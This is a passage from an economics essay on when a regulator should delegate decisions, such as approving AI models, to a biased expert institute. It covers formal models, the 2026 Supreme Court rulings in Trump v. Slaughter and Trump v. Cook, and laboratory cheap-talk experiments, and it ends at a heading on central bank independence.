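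Suppose the regulator expects θ to be 0.5 and the institute expects 0.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. A successful test gives a reading of θ with an error of the same size, so each side moves halfway from its own expectation to the reading. If the institute agreed with the regulator, a successful test would be worth 0.02 to it, because the expected squared error would fall from 0.04 to 0.02. An institute that disagrees also hopes to change the regulator's mind. Without a reading, the regulator will set 0.5, which the institute thinks is 0.1 too low. After a reading, the two are 0.05 apart, which adds 0.1² − 0.05² = 0.0075 to the value of the test.

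However, the institute hides some readings. After a reading of 0.4, the regulator would set 0.45 but the institute wants 0.5, so the institute claims to have found nothing. The regulator expects this. If it thinks that half of all tests succeed, it sets about 0.488 when it hears nothing, and the institute hides readings between about 0.28 and 0.48. The regulator's suspicion also hurts an institute whose test really did fail, which Che and Kartik call prejudice. Because the institute wants to avoid this, a successful test is worth about 0.030 to it, 50% more than to the institute that agrees with the regulator.

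If the cost of effort rises with its square and the institute that disagrees with the regulator succeeds half the time, the one that agrees would succeed about a third of the time. The regulator's loss is 0.030 with the institute that disagrees, of which hidden readings account for less than 0.0005, and 0.033 with the one that agrees. Che and Kartik prove that, in their model, some difference of opinion is always better than none, because as the difference shrinks, the damage from hiding vanishes faster than the gain in effort.

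The regulator gets this benefit only if it keeps the decision. If the institute decides, it has nobody to persuade. When it finds nothing, it sets 0.6, which it considers right, so a test is again worth only 0.02 to it. The regulator then loses 0.041, slightly more than the 0.04 it would lose with no institute.

Aghion and Tirole reach the opposite conclusion because their principal may find the answer herself and make the agent's work useless, whereas Che and Kartik's decision-maker has no other source. In Hidir and Migrow's *Credibility, efficiency and the structure of authority* (2019), both sides can investigate a choice between two options, and they agree on the choice once either knows the facts. Suppose refusal and approval are equally likely to be right, and a correct refusal is worth 0.7 to the institute and a correct approval 0.3, with the values reversed for the regulator. The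 regulator hands over the decision but recommends approval unless it has learned that refusal is right. An institute that has found nothing follows this advice if it expects the regulator to find the answer at least 57 per cent of the time. A regulator that is good enough at investigating can therefore delegate, get the decision it prefers when neither side knows the answer, and still make a less capable institute work harder than it would as an adviser.

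A difference in preferences gives much weaker incentives than a difference of opinion. If the institute shared the regulator's expectations but always wanted 0.1 more precaution, the gap between them would be 0.1 both before and after a test, and the test would be worth 0.02. Preferences matter more when combined with a difference of opinion. If both sides saw every reading, an institute that wanted 0.1 more precaution and also expected θ to be 0.1 higher would value a test at 0.0375. One that wanted 0.1 more precaution but expected θ to be 0.1 lower would value it at 0.0175, because it would expect the evidence to lead the regulator to choose less precaution.

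The regulator also can't count on multiplying the effort by hiring rival experts. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) shows that when experts only want to move the decision-maker's belief in one direction or the other, each investigates less as the others investigate more.

### An expert who is less sure than you are

In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser chooses how much effort to put into finding evidence, but not what kind of evidence to look for. *Optimally Biased Expertise* lets the expert gather any kind of evidence, at a cost that rises with how much it reduces his uncertainty and that he alone bears. Both sides want the correct option and differ only in their initial beliefs about which option that is. An expert who is nearly sure of the answer gathers little evidence, and mostly checks the case he already thinks likely.

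Suppose a regulator must approve or refuse a model that it is 90 per cent sure is safe. Evidence is easy enough to gather that an expert with no initial view would reach the right answer 91 per cent of the time.

| Expert's initial credence that the model is safe | Safe models approved | Dangerous models refused | Right decisions, by the regulator's credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 10% | 90.9% |
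| 75% | 97.6% | 71% | 94.9% |
| 50% | 90.9% | 91% | 90.9% |

An expert who shares the regulator's view does hardly better than approving every model, which would be right 90 per cent of the time. The best expert's odds that a model is safe are the square root of the regulator's. Here the regulator's odds are 9 to 1, so the expert's should be 3 to 1, a credence of 75 per cent. A regulator with a credence of 70 per cent would want an expert at about 60 per cent. The rule holds however much the evidence costs, but it assumes that approving a dangerous model and refusing a safe one are equally bad.

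As in other yes-or-no decisions, the outcome here is the same whether the expert decides or only recommends. If the 75 per cent expert recommends refusal, the regulator's credence that the model is dangerous rises from 10 to 77 per cent, so the regulator refuses. This holds because the regulator sees only the recommendation. If it could inspect the evidence, or see how the expert had looked for it, it would sometimes overrule him, and he would investigate differently.

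Forbidding options doesn't help in this model either. Szalay's regulator can remove a safe compromise, but here every option is either right or wrong, and banning the one most likely to be right means losing it when it is right. *Optimally Biased Expertise* also questions how far Che and Kartik's result extends. It suggests that an adviser who can choose his evidence, such as an institute that designs its own tests, would probably look for different evidence rather than more.

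### Delegating to someone in between

If the expert's bias is large and the regulator can't change it, the regulator can still hand the decision to an intermediary whom the expert advises, an arrangement Dessein studied. In the uniform example, where the expert again knows θ, an institute with a bias of 0.3 can't credibly tell the regulator anything, and full delegation to it is worse than deciding alone. Suppose the regulator instead gives the decision to an official with a bias of 0.15. The institute's bias differs from the official's by only 0.15, so it can credibly say whether θ is below or above 0.2, and the official sets 0.25 or 0.75 accordingly. The regulator's loss falls to 0.066, from 0.083 when deciding alone.

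An intermediary does better than both full delegation and deciding alone when the institute's bias is between 1/6 and about 0.35, and the best intermediary has a bias between the regulator's and the institute's. When the institute's bias is smaller, full delegation does so little harm that any loss of information outweighs the control gained from an intermediary. A ceiling of 0.7 on the institute's decisions would give a loss of 0.054, which is lower than the loss with the official, so an intermediary is mainly useful when the regulator can't enforce a ceiling.

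Liang's *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* studies a minister who can reach the informed junior official only through a senior one. The minister can get the best ceiling imposed on the junior if and only if the senior's bias lies between hers and the junior's. If the junior has a bias of 0.1 and the senior has 0.2, the senior will add a floor of 0.3 that the minister doesn't want, raising her loss from 0.0087 to 0.0153. She should still put the less biased of these two officials in the informed junior post, because swapping them would raise her loss to 0.029.

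### Can anyone choose a bias on purpose?

In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff famously argued for deliberately appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does, although his reason was credibility, not effort. Nobody can measure an expert's bias precisely, and it may change after the appointment, but the models assume that it is known and fixed. *Optimally Biased Expertise* supposes that experts' opinions are public because they have reputations to keep up, but concedes that candidates may present their views strategically. In the example, an expert who wants the job has an incentive to claim a credence of 75 per cent.

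The room for error in choosing an expert depends on the kind of misalignment. In the approve-or-refuse example, there is plenty. Experts with credences of 65 and 85 per cent would be right about 94 per cent of the time, and anyone between 50 and 90 per cent does at least as well as an expert who agrees with the regulator. The regulator does badly only if it appoints someone on the wrong side of the question. An expert with a credence of 30 per cent would be right 79 per cent of the time, which is worse than approving everything. In Ball and Gao's setting, there is little room for error. If the bias grew from 0.036 to 0.1, the regulator's loss would rise to about 0.032 even if it redesigned the menu, and the extra loss would be more than three times the gain it had hoped for. That result isn't a good reason for a regulator to seek out an institute with different values.

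*Optimally Biased Expertise* shows that when an expert leans too strongly towards one option, a bonus for choosing the other can offset the excess. But the regulator has to know the expert's bias to set the bonus, and a public body could hardly pay its safety testers extra for approving models. Liang suggests that a minister who doesn't know a junior official's bias may do best to give full authority to a senior official who knows it.

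Shared evidence also shrinks differences of opinion. In Che and Kartik's model, one disclosed reading narrows the gap between the institute and the regulator from 0.1 to 0.05, and the persuasion motive for a second test of the same kind falls from 0.0075 to 0.0014. To preserve that motive, the regulator would have to keep appointing people who haven't yet been persuaded.

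## What happens if the decision-maker can overrule or dismiss the expert?

Delegation beats advice in the running example only if the regulator leaves the institute's decisions alone. If the regulator is free to overrule the institute, it can subtract the bias of 0.1 from any decision it sees and avoid a loss of 0.01.

Once the institute expects the regulator to cut its decisions, it exaggerates, and the arrangement becomes cheap talk again, even if the law calls it delegation. The regulator's average loss rises from 0.01 to 0.031. A ceiling on the institute's decisions doesn't help, because the regulator has the same reason to cut any decision below the ceiling. The regulator gains when it overrules the institute by surprise, but on average it would be better off without the power to do so.

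### When a reputation can replace a rule

A regulator may have a reason not to overrule an expert even if no rule prevents it. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) assumes that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. She can't give away the right to decide, but she can promise not to use it, and she will keep the promise if she would lose enough later by breaking it.

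Suppose the institute decides on one model a year, and if the regulator ever overrules it, the two sides go back to advice for good. Overruling gains the regulator b² once. In every later year it loses the difference between advice and delegation. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the regulator gives to next year's loss compared with this year's. The year after that gets a weight of δ², and so on, and these weights add up to δ/(1 − δ). The regulator keeps its promise if

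b² ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (loss with advice − loss with delegation)

In words, the gain from overruling today must not exceed the discounted value of everything that delegation would save in later years.

| Bias b | Gain from overruling once | Yearly saving from delegation | Smallest δ at which the promise holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0032 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0134 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0208 | 0.32 |
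| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0208 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0208 | 0.75 |

To keep its promise, the regulator must care about next year's loss at least a third as much as this year's if the bias is 0.1, and at least three quarters as much if the bias is 0.25. Adding the best ceiling makes the promise somewhat easier to keep, because delegation then reduces the loss more. At a bias of 0.2, for example, the required weight on next year's loss, δ, falls from 0.66 to 0.56.

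In *Relational Delegation* (2007), Alonso and Matouschek worked out the best arrangement for every level of the principal's patience. In their model, the principal stays permanently and deals with a series of agents who each serve once, so each new agent must be able to see how she treated the earlier ones. They found that when the bias is small, a ceiling is best for almost any distribution of θ.

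A regulator too impatient to keep a promise of full delegation can sometimes keep a promise to accept the institute's choice from a few levels. Suppose it offers only 0.12, 0.35 and 0.78. The regulator then learns only which of three intervals θ is in, and each level is 0.05 above the regulator's best guess for that interval. Overruling would gain the regulator 0.0025, compared with 0.01 under full delegation. The average loss is 0.018, between the losses from full delegation and advice, and the regulator can keep its promise if δ is at least 0.17.

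In politics, δ depends on the chance of staying in office and the time between decisions, as well as on patience. If a minister has a 30 per cent chance of being in office next year and cares only about what happens while she is there, her δ for annual decisions is at most 0.3, too low for full delegation at a bias of 0.1. It would be higher if her successor inherited her reputation. A regulator that discounts by 10 per cent a year has a δ of 0.9 for annual decisions, but only 0.35 for decisions ten years apart.

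The regulator has the most reason to break its promise in important cases. If one model matters ten times as much as the usual one, the regulator gains 0.1 by overruling the institute on it, while the later savings stay the same. It then needs a δ of at least 0.83 to keep its promise. An informal understanding can therefore last through years of routine approvals and still fail on the model that matters most.

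### Dismissal as a way of overruling

A decision-maker who can't change a decision may still be able to dismiss the person who made it. Suppose the regulator dismisses any head of the institute who sets a level above 0.5, and the heads want to keep their jobs. The threat then works as a ceiling of 0.5, even without a legal limit. The regulator's loss is 0.046, compared with 0.031 if it took advice instead. It would prefer to dismiss only the heads who add 0.1 to what they found, but once some heads stop doing this, it can't tell which ones still do. A level of 0.6 might come from a head who found 0.5 and added 0.1, or from one who found 0.6 and added nothing.

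Unlike overruling, dismissal lets the decision-maker choose a successor. A new head who shared the regulator's goals and knew as much as the old one would reduce the loss to zero. But if her estimates of θ were typically off by 0.1, the loss would be 0.01, the same as with the biased expert. So replacing an expert with an ally helps only if the ally's typical error is smaller than the expert's bias.

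### *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about the president's power to dismiss experts. One, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned the Federal Trade Commission, whose five members serve seven-year terms. The law allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Court ruled for him, six to three.

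Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officers who use that power act for him and he must be able to dismiss them. He relied on the debates of the first Congress in 1789 and on *Myers v. United States* (1926). In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had allowed Congress to protect FTC members from dismissal, on the theory that they assisted Congress and the courts and had no executive power. Roberts answered that the FTC issues binding rules, decides cases against companies, sues them for penalties and now administers some 80 statutes. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, keeping only the point that a body with no executive power need not answer to the president.

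Roberts's main practical argument was about accountability. If the president controls those who carry out the laws, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". He also argued that protecting officials from the president often leaves them more dependent on Congress, which still controls their budgets and powers. If so, a law that stops the president from overruling experts may only give Congress more influence over them.

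Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson. She repeated the argument from *Humphrey's Executor* that nobody can rely on an official to resist the person who can dismiss him at will. She pointed out that presidents already influenced the FTC by choosing its chair and shaping its budget, and could still remove members for poor performance. She argued that long terms and two-party membership mean little without protection from removal, because a president can dismiss everyone from the other party; only two commissioners remained at the FTC.

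Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority but doubted whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. The basic model leaves out this problem because the party that delegates is also the one that may overrule. In the US government, Congress delegates but the president can dismiss the officials, so Congress can't promise them the independence that delegation requires.

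In the running example, suppose Congress delegates to a commission with a bias of 0.1, for a loss of 0.01, and a president who wants 0.3 more precaution than Congress then takes control of it. If the commissioners do as he wishes, Congress's loss rises to 0.09, more than the 0.083 it would have lost by writing a fixed level of 0.5 into the statute. If Congress then tries to take the power back, the president can veto the law, as Gorsuch noted, and Congress needs two thirds of both houses to override him. Gorsuch wants the Court to limit how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over in the first place.

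### *Trump v. Cook*

The same day, the Supreme Court also decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which kept Lisa Cook in office as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while her lawsuit continues. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 a federal housing official accused Cook of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, the year before she joined the board, and within days President Trump tried to dismiss her. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years.

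Roberts again wrote the majority opinion, this time joined by Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh and Jackson in a five-to-four vote. The government argued that courts can't review a president's finding of cause and that, if they can, any concern about a governor's conduct or integrity is enough. The majority answered that either rule would in effect let the president dismiss governors at will. It also rejected Cook's argument that nothing she did before taking office could count as cause. It set no precise test, but it required a substantial reason that shows the governor is unfit for the post and isn't merely a way to get a more agreeable one. The judges interpreted "cause" for themselves, as they now do when they review agencies' readings of the law.

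The Court ruled on the narrower ground that the statute entitled Cook to an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before her removal, and the president had given her neither. The Court didn't decide whether the accusation, if true, would be cause. It seems the president could therefore try again after hearing her side, though that is an inference from the opinion.

Justices Thomas, Alito and Barrett dissented, and Justice Gorsuch joined Alito's dissent. According to the majority, Thomas thought that the bar for cause is low and that courts can't order an official's reinstatement while a case is pending.

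The majority's reasoning is close to the economic argument for commitment. Roberts recalled that during the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless, and it then had to "tie its own hands" by giving a bank control of the currency. He also explained that a power to dismiss does harm even if nobody uses it, because knowing that any past misstep could serve as a pretext for dismissal would affect how a governor voted.

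The Court reconciled its two decisions on historical grounds. The founders had kept the First and Second Banks of the United States largely outside presidential control, and the majority saw the Federal Reserve as the successor to those banks. Sotomayor, in her *Slaughter* dissent, asked why the same reasoning should protect only bodies that deal with monetary policy. Nothing in the economic models supports that limit, because the value of commitment in those models depends on the expert's bias, what the expert knows and how strongly the decision-maker is tempted to interfere.

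### What is left for new expert bodies

After *Slaughter*, Congress could still create a body with the power to refuse AI models, but a president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will. Refusing a model counts as executive power under any of the Court's tests, and the exception for the Federal Reserve is based on a banking history that an AI regulator doesn't share.

A purely advisory body may be able to keep its protection from dismissal, though the Supreme Court didn't decide this. The majority contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress to legislate. It added that Congress may set up independent bodies to assist its own work. It is unclear which bodies this covers. Justice Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, among the agencies that the ruling may change.

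The safest design, by inference, is a body that reports to Congress, publishes its findings and has no power to make rules, issue orders or sue. Letting it force companies to hand over their models would weaken its legal position. Congress also could not easily make the body's findings binding while calling it advisory. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Comptroller General, an official whom only Congress can remove, calculated budget cuts that the president then had to carry out. A law under which an institute's credence automatically triggered a ban would look similar.

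An adviser inside the executive branch has less protection. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, noted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the *Slaughter* majority made no exception for the civil service rules that protect ordinary federal employees. Protection from removal also doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen to the adviser, and the US AI institute lost influence for other reasons.

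Congress may therefore have to choose between a protected adviser and an unprotected decision-maker. In the running example, if Congress set the level itself after hearing a protected adviser with a bias of 0.1, it would lose 0.031. If an agency under the president's control decided, Congress would lose the square of the president's bias. The adviser is the better choice unless the president's bias is less than about 0.18. This assumes Congress could act on advice about each model, which it rarely has time to do.

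### When keeping control is worth the cost

The democratic case for keeping control also fits the model. Suppose an election brings in a government that wants 0.3 less precaution than its predecessor in every case. The institute hasn't changed, but its bias relative to the government is now 0.4. If the new government honours the old promise to accept any level up to 0.9, it loses 0.147, more than the 0.083 it would lose by deciding alone. The same can happen without an election if the original government misjudged the institute's bias.

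But if every new government could freely cancel the arrangement, the institute would have to consider the next government's wishes as well as the evidence. Long terms protect experts from this pressure but also prolong mistaken appointments.

Making interference burdensome is a compromise between allowing it freely and forbidding it. Suppose overruling the institute imposes a loss of slightly more than 0.01 on the regulator, perhaps because it must publish its reasons and defend them before a legislature. The regulator will then leave alone an institute with a bias of 0.1, since the correction would gain it only 0.01, but will still overrule one with a bias of 0.4, where the correction would gain it 0.16. The loss has to suit the expected bias. If it were only 0.0025, the institute could count on no more than the menu of three levels.

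The protection in *Cook* is similar. A president can still remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, but he must first present his evidence and hear the governor's answer, and then persuade a court that the cause is serious.

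## Do people in experiments delegate when they should?

The theory assumes that experts mislead whenever they benefit from it, and that decision-makers foresee this and choose the arrangement that loses them the least. Economists have tested both assumptions by putting volunteers in the two roles and paying them by results. Many volunteers kept the decision when, under the basic theory, they should have delegated it. In the experiment with the most detailed results, they did no worse for keeping it, because the advice they got was better than the basic theory predicts.

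### How honest advisers turn out to be

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) reports the first direct test of Crawford and Sobel's model. A sender saw a number from 1 to 4 and sent a message to a receiver, who then chose a number from 1 to 4. The further apart the experimenters set the two sides' preferences, the less often the receiver's choice matched the sender's number. The design couldn't show much more, because 2 and 3 were equally good choices for a receiver who had learned nothing, so such a receiver could look well informed by going along with the message.

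Cai and Wang (2003) designed a sharper test in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*. The sender saw 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, each equally likely, and the receiver chose any whole number from 1 to 9. She earned 110 points for matching the sender's number, minus 10 if she missed by 1, 26 if she missed by 2 and 70 if she missed by 4. The sender did best when her choice exceeded his number by a fixed bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. These biases are roughly 0.05, 0.12, 0.2 and 0.4 on the regulator's scale from 0 to 1.

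| Sender's bias | What advice can convey in theory | Receiver's points with advice, in theory | Receiver's points if the sender decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The exact number | 110 | 102 to 110 |
| 1.2 | Whether it is below 5 | 95 | 102 |
| 2 | Whether it is 1 | 87 | 89 |
| 4 | Nothing | 72 | 63 |

Cai and Wang did not let anyone delegate, so the last column is calculated from their payoffs, assuming the sender would pick the number he liked best.

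As the theory predicts, messages became less informative as the bias grew, but senders were more honest than predicted. At a bias of 4, messages should have conveyed nothing, so a sender who said "5" should have been equally likely to have seen any of the five numbers. Instead, he had seen 1 in 44 per cent of cases, 5 in 29 per cent, and 7 or 9 in only 11 per cent. Some senders saw 1 and named the 5 they wanted, while others saw 5 and told the truth. A receiver who understood this would have chosen 3 and earned about 80 points on average. One who chose 5, because she either believed the message or ignored it, would have earned about 70.

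Many receivers did not recognize that senders were more honest than theory predicts, and receivers' average earnings stayed close to the predicted level. Cai and Wang explain this by sorting about three quarters of their subjects into types. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed what they were told. Slightly more sophisticated senders named the number they wanted the receiver to choose, and receivers at a similar level subtracted the sender's bias. Because the experimenters paired people at random, believers often met liars and sceptics often met honest senders, and these mismatches cancelled the gain from the extra honesty.

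The over-honesty persisted when Cai and Wang changed the payoffs or the permitted messages, and when senders saw only a noisy signal of the number. It showed no sign of fading over 31 rounds. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (Minozzi and Woon, 2025) reports that 25 years of experiments support the theory's prediction that advice gets worse as preferences diverge, but give little or no support to its exact predictions about messages and actions. Biased advisers also improved decisions in an experiment in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (Battaglini, Lai and colleagues, 2017), where committee members advised a legislature.

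The two main explanations for why subjects are more honest than theory predicts are complementary, according to Lafky, Lai and Lim. People may dislike lying, or they may start from simple honesty and think only a step or two ahead. *Cheap Talk Games*, a replication with Taiwanese subjects, gives some support to the second explanation. The subjects were over-honest in a game with five states but came closer to the theory in a simpler game with three. If the second explanation is right, professional advisers who have had years to think about their position may be less honest than the volunteers.

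### How over-honest advice narrows the gap

In theory, the institute would answer any discount by exaggerating more, but the experiments suggest that people stop after a step or two. Suppose a third of institutes report θ truthfully, a third add 0.1 and a third add 0.2, and the regulator can't tell which kind it faces. Leaving aside the ends of the scale, its best response is to subtract 0.1 from every report. Its average loss is then 0.0067, which is lower than both the 0.031 that the theory predicts for advice at a bias of 0.1 and the 0.01 lost under full delegation.

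The regulator can subtract any exaggeration it expects, so its loss depends only on how much the exaggeration varies. Advice of this kind beats full delegation when the standard deviation of the exaggeration is smaller than the bias. If the three kinds of institute added 0, 0.15 and 0.3, the loss would be 0.015 and delegation would be better. Blume, Lai and Lim describe models in which lying lowers the expert's payoff or some listeners are naive. Every expert in these models inflates his report by a predictable amount, so a sophisticated listener can recover the truth exactly.

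The regulator also has to use the advice well. If its own officials were equally likely to subtract 0, 0.1 or 0.2, the loss in the first example would double to 0.013, and delegation would again be better. Similarly, Cai and Wang's receivers who faced a bias of 1.2 would probably have earned about 7 points more per round by letting the sender decide, since receivers' average earnings were close to the theory's figures.

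Senders may also become less honest over time. In Minozzi and Woon's (2016) *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, two senders, each with private information about his own preferences, reported to one receiver at the same time. They exaggerated more and more until communication broke down. Cai and Wang found no such trend with a single sender, so a regulator may have more reason to worry about growing exaggeration when it consults rival experts.

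### What people do when they can delegate

In *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) let decision-makers choose between delegating fully and asking for advice. In one of two games, the expert's favourite option was the worst one for the decision-maker, but the two sides agreed about the other three. Advice was clearly better there, and decision-makers almost always kept the decision and heard the truth. In the other game, the expert had a reason to make the same claim whatever he knew, so in theory his advice was worthless and the decision-maker should have delegated. Most choices were to delegate, but a substantial minority of decision-makers kept the decision. Lai and Lim attribute this to a belief that the expert would reveal something useful, which was reasonable because he often did.

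Neither game let the decision-maker limit the expert's choices, although delegating with limits is usually best in theory. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof point out in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation* (2016) that a decision-maker in the first game could have done as well by delegating and forbidding the one harmful option as by getting honest advice. Their own experiment, run in Amsterdam with 230 people, allowed such limits. They later added 236 people and analysed both groups together in a 2026 paper, so the two papers don't count as separate tests.

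In their game, only the worker knows which of four situations has come up, and he and the manager disagree about the best project only in the fourth. In that situation, project A gives the manager 120 points and the worker 10, project C gives the manager 10 and the worker 120, and project B gives each 80. The experimenters set the chance of this conflict at 25, 40 or 60 per cent. Each manager spent 20 rounds deciding after a message from the worker and 20 rounds letting the worker decide within limits she set. Then, in another 20 rounds, she chose between the two arrangements.

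A manager who knows nothing does best by choosing A at all three levels of conflict. The next table shows how many points per round each arrangement added to the payoff from A. The actual gains come from the rounds in which the experimenters imposed the arrangement, and the delegation rates come from the first ten rounds in which managers chose.

| Chance of conflict | Best limits in theory | Gain from delegation, theory | Gain from delegation, actual | Gain from advice, theory | Gain from advice, actual | Managers' choices to delegate |
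|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | None | 22.5 | 21.2 | 17.5 | 23.0 | 37% |
| 40% | Forbid C | 6.0 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 35% |
| 60% | Allow only A | 0 | −9.5 | 0 | −3.5 | 29% |

The theory behind the gains from advice assumes that each side always responds to the same information in the same way. If so, managers should always delegate when the chance of conflict is 25 per cent. According to the 2016 paper, they did so only 40 per cent of the time over all 20 rounds of choice, but this does not appear to have reduced their earnings. Managers who delegated earned 74.2 points per round and those who took advice earned 76.5, a difference that could be due to chance. At a 40 per cent chance of conflict, managers who kept the decision were right to do so, because advice was clearly better than delegation in the imposed rounds.

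Workers earned less when managers kept control. With a 25 per cent chance of conflict, they earned 91.5 points per round when they made the decision and 75.4 when they only advised. Delegating would therefore have raised the two sides' combined earnings.

The advice was useful because workers lied selectively. They almost always told the truth when interests agreed. When interests conflicted, they admitted it only 2, 7 and 12 per cent of the time as the chance of conflict rose, and otherwise claimed to be in one of the situations where B or C was best for both. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof show that selfish players can sustain a similar pattern if both sides sometimes vary their behaviour, so the workers were not necessarily more honest than self-interest predicts. A manager who hears that C is best chooses A some of the time, which makes the claim risky for a worker who is lying. In theory,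 this would make advice worth 24.1 points at a 25 per cent chance of conflict, slightly more than the best form of delegation. But it can't explain why advice still influenced managers when the chance of conflict was 60 per cent, since selfish managers should then have ignored all messages.

A few trusting managers could explain why selfish workers are honest when interests agree. If more than one manager in ten believes whatever she hears, honesty is the worker's best choice in those cases, because it will sometimes get him the project they both want. More sceptical managers then benefit from this honesty too.

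A dislike of lying played a smaller part. In a separate game, where workers always earned more by overstating a number, 34 per cent of them told the truth every time. But these workers were hardly more honest than the others in the main game when interests conflicted. The form of the message mattered somewhat more. With a 40 per cent chance of conflict, workers who could only make factual statements were honest about a conflict 16 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for those who could only recommend a project. Managers also trusted factual claims more. With a 25 per cent chance of conflict, they chose C 54 per cent of the time after being told that the situation was the third one, where C was best for both, and 22 per cent of the time after a recommendation of C. They were too suspicious in both cases, since C was usually the more profitable choice.

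### Setting limits badly

Managers generally tightened the limits as conflict became more likely, as the theory recommends, but they often didn't tighten them enough. At a 60 per cent chance of conflict, they should have allowed only A. In the imposed rounds they allowed two projects 45 per cent of the time and all three 13 per cent. Allowing A and B loses the manager about 9 points per round on average, and allowing all three loses her 39. These generous limits account for almost all of the 9.5 points that managers lost by delegating. Taking advice did less damage because a manager who distrusted a message could still choose A.

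Managers did delegate less when they couldn't set any limits. In the second group's last ten rounds, full delegation was their only alternative to keeping control. The share who delegated fell from 35 to 15 per cent when the chance of conflict was 40 per cent, and from 29 to 6 per cent when it was 60 per cent. Keeping control was the right choice in both cases. So an experiment that offers only full delegation, as Lai and Lim's did, may make people look more reluctant to delegate than they are.

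Limits could also backfire if experts resent them. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) found that some people work less willingly for a boss who restricts them. The Amsterdam workers rarely retaliated. Their clearest opportunity to do so came when C was best for both sides but the manager had forbidden it. B then gave the manager and the worker 10 points each, and A gave them nothing. Workers chose A, out of spite or by mistake, in only 3 to 10 per cent of these cases.

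### A taste for control

People may also keep decisions because they like making them. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, and Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, tried to measure how much people value control beyond what it earns them. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, used a game based on Aghion and Tirole's model, where the expert has to work to become informed. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof report that decision-makers in that game delegated too rarely, possibly because they disliked being overruled.

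A small premium is enough to change the decision. In the Amsterdam game with a 25 per cent chance of conflict, the basic theory predicts that the manager earns 72.5 points by delegating and 67.5 by taking advice. In Cai and Wang's game with a bias of 1.2, delegating would earn the receiver 102 points and advice earns 95. In both cases, a decision-maker willing to give up about 7 per cent of her earnings to stay in charge would keep the decision, even if the advice were no better than the theory predicts.

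It is hard to tell whether a taste for control affected the Amsterdam managers. At a 25 per cent chance of conflict, delegating and asking for advice paid about equally, yet managers kept the decision about 60 per cent of the time, which suggests a mild preference for control. But their answers to questions about control, power and authority didn't predict who delegated. Managers who had earned more from delegation than from advice in the earlier rounds were more likely to delegate later. Nearly all the managers could still have had a taste for control, since a shared taste wouldn't show up as a difference between them.

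A preference for keeping control may matter more in government than in the laboratory. A manager in an experiment who keeps control when she should delegate earns less herself, but when a minister does the same, most of the loss falls on the public.

### From the laboratory to institutions

In Amsterdam, the predicted advantage of delegation was only 5 points per round, worth 2 cents, or 40 cents over the 20 rounds of choice. Participants earned 20 to 26 euros on average for about two hours, and few people would work hard to find the best arrangement for another 40 cents. With more at stake, decision-makers might choose more carefully, but experts would also have more to gain by lying.

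The experiments also left out features of real institutions. The computer paired each manager with a new worker at random in each round, so nobody could build a reputation for honesty the way a public body can. Participants usually had to pick from a fixed list of messages, and Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof note that people tend to lie more in that format than when they can write freely. Both design choices probably make advice worse in the laboratory than in real institutions.

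Other features of the experiment favour delegation. The computer held every manager to her choice, whereas governments can often go back on theirs. The managers also knew every payoff and the exact chance of conflict, which they needed to set sensible limits. Even so, many set the limits too loosely, and a legislature that has to guess how far an expert body's wishes differ from its own would probably do worse.

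The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that advice gets worse as interests diverge, which has held across different games, payoffs and countries. The point at which delegation becomes better than advice is much less certain, because it depends on how honest the experts are and how well the decision-maker interprets their advice. None of these experiments tested Dessein's case directly. Cai and Wang used a constant bias but no delegation, while the Amsterdam experiment allowed delegation but used a conflict of interest that was present only some of the time.

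Evidence from real organisations is harder to interpret because, as Cai and Wang point out, field data rarely show what an adviser privately knew, what he told the decision-maker or how far their preferences differed. Many organisations make decisions centrally, which might mean that advice works well, that bosses like control or that bosses can't commit to leaving subordinates alone. Central banks are easier to study because governments have formally delegated to them and their results appear in published inflation figures.

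## What does central bank independence show about delegating to a biased expert?

Most rich countries let a central bank set interest rates without the government's approval, and economists have often argued that the bank should dislike inflation more than the government does. This resembles Dessein's arrangement, in which a well-informed expert with a known bias makes the decisions, but the classic argument for independence is that the government can't keep its own promises, not that the bank is well informed.

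### Why a government can't promise low inflation

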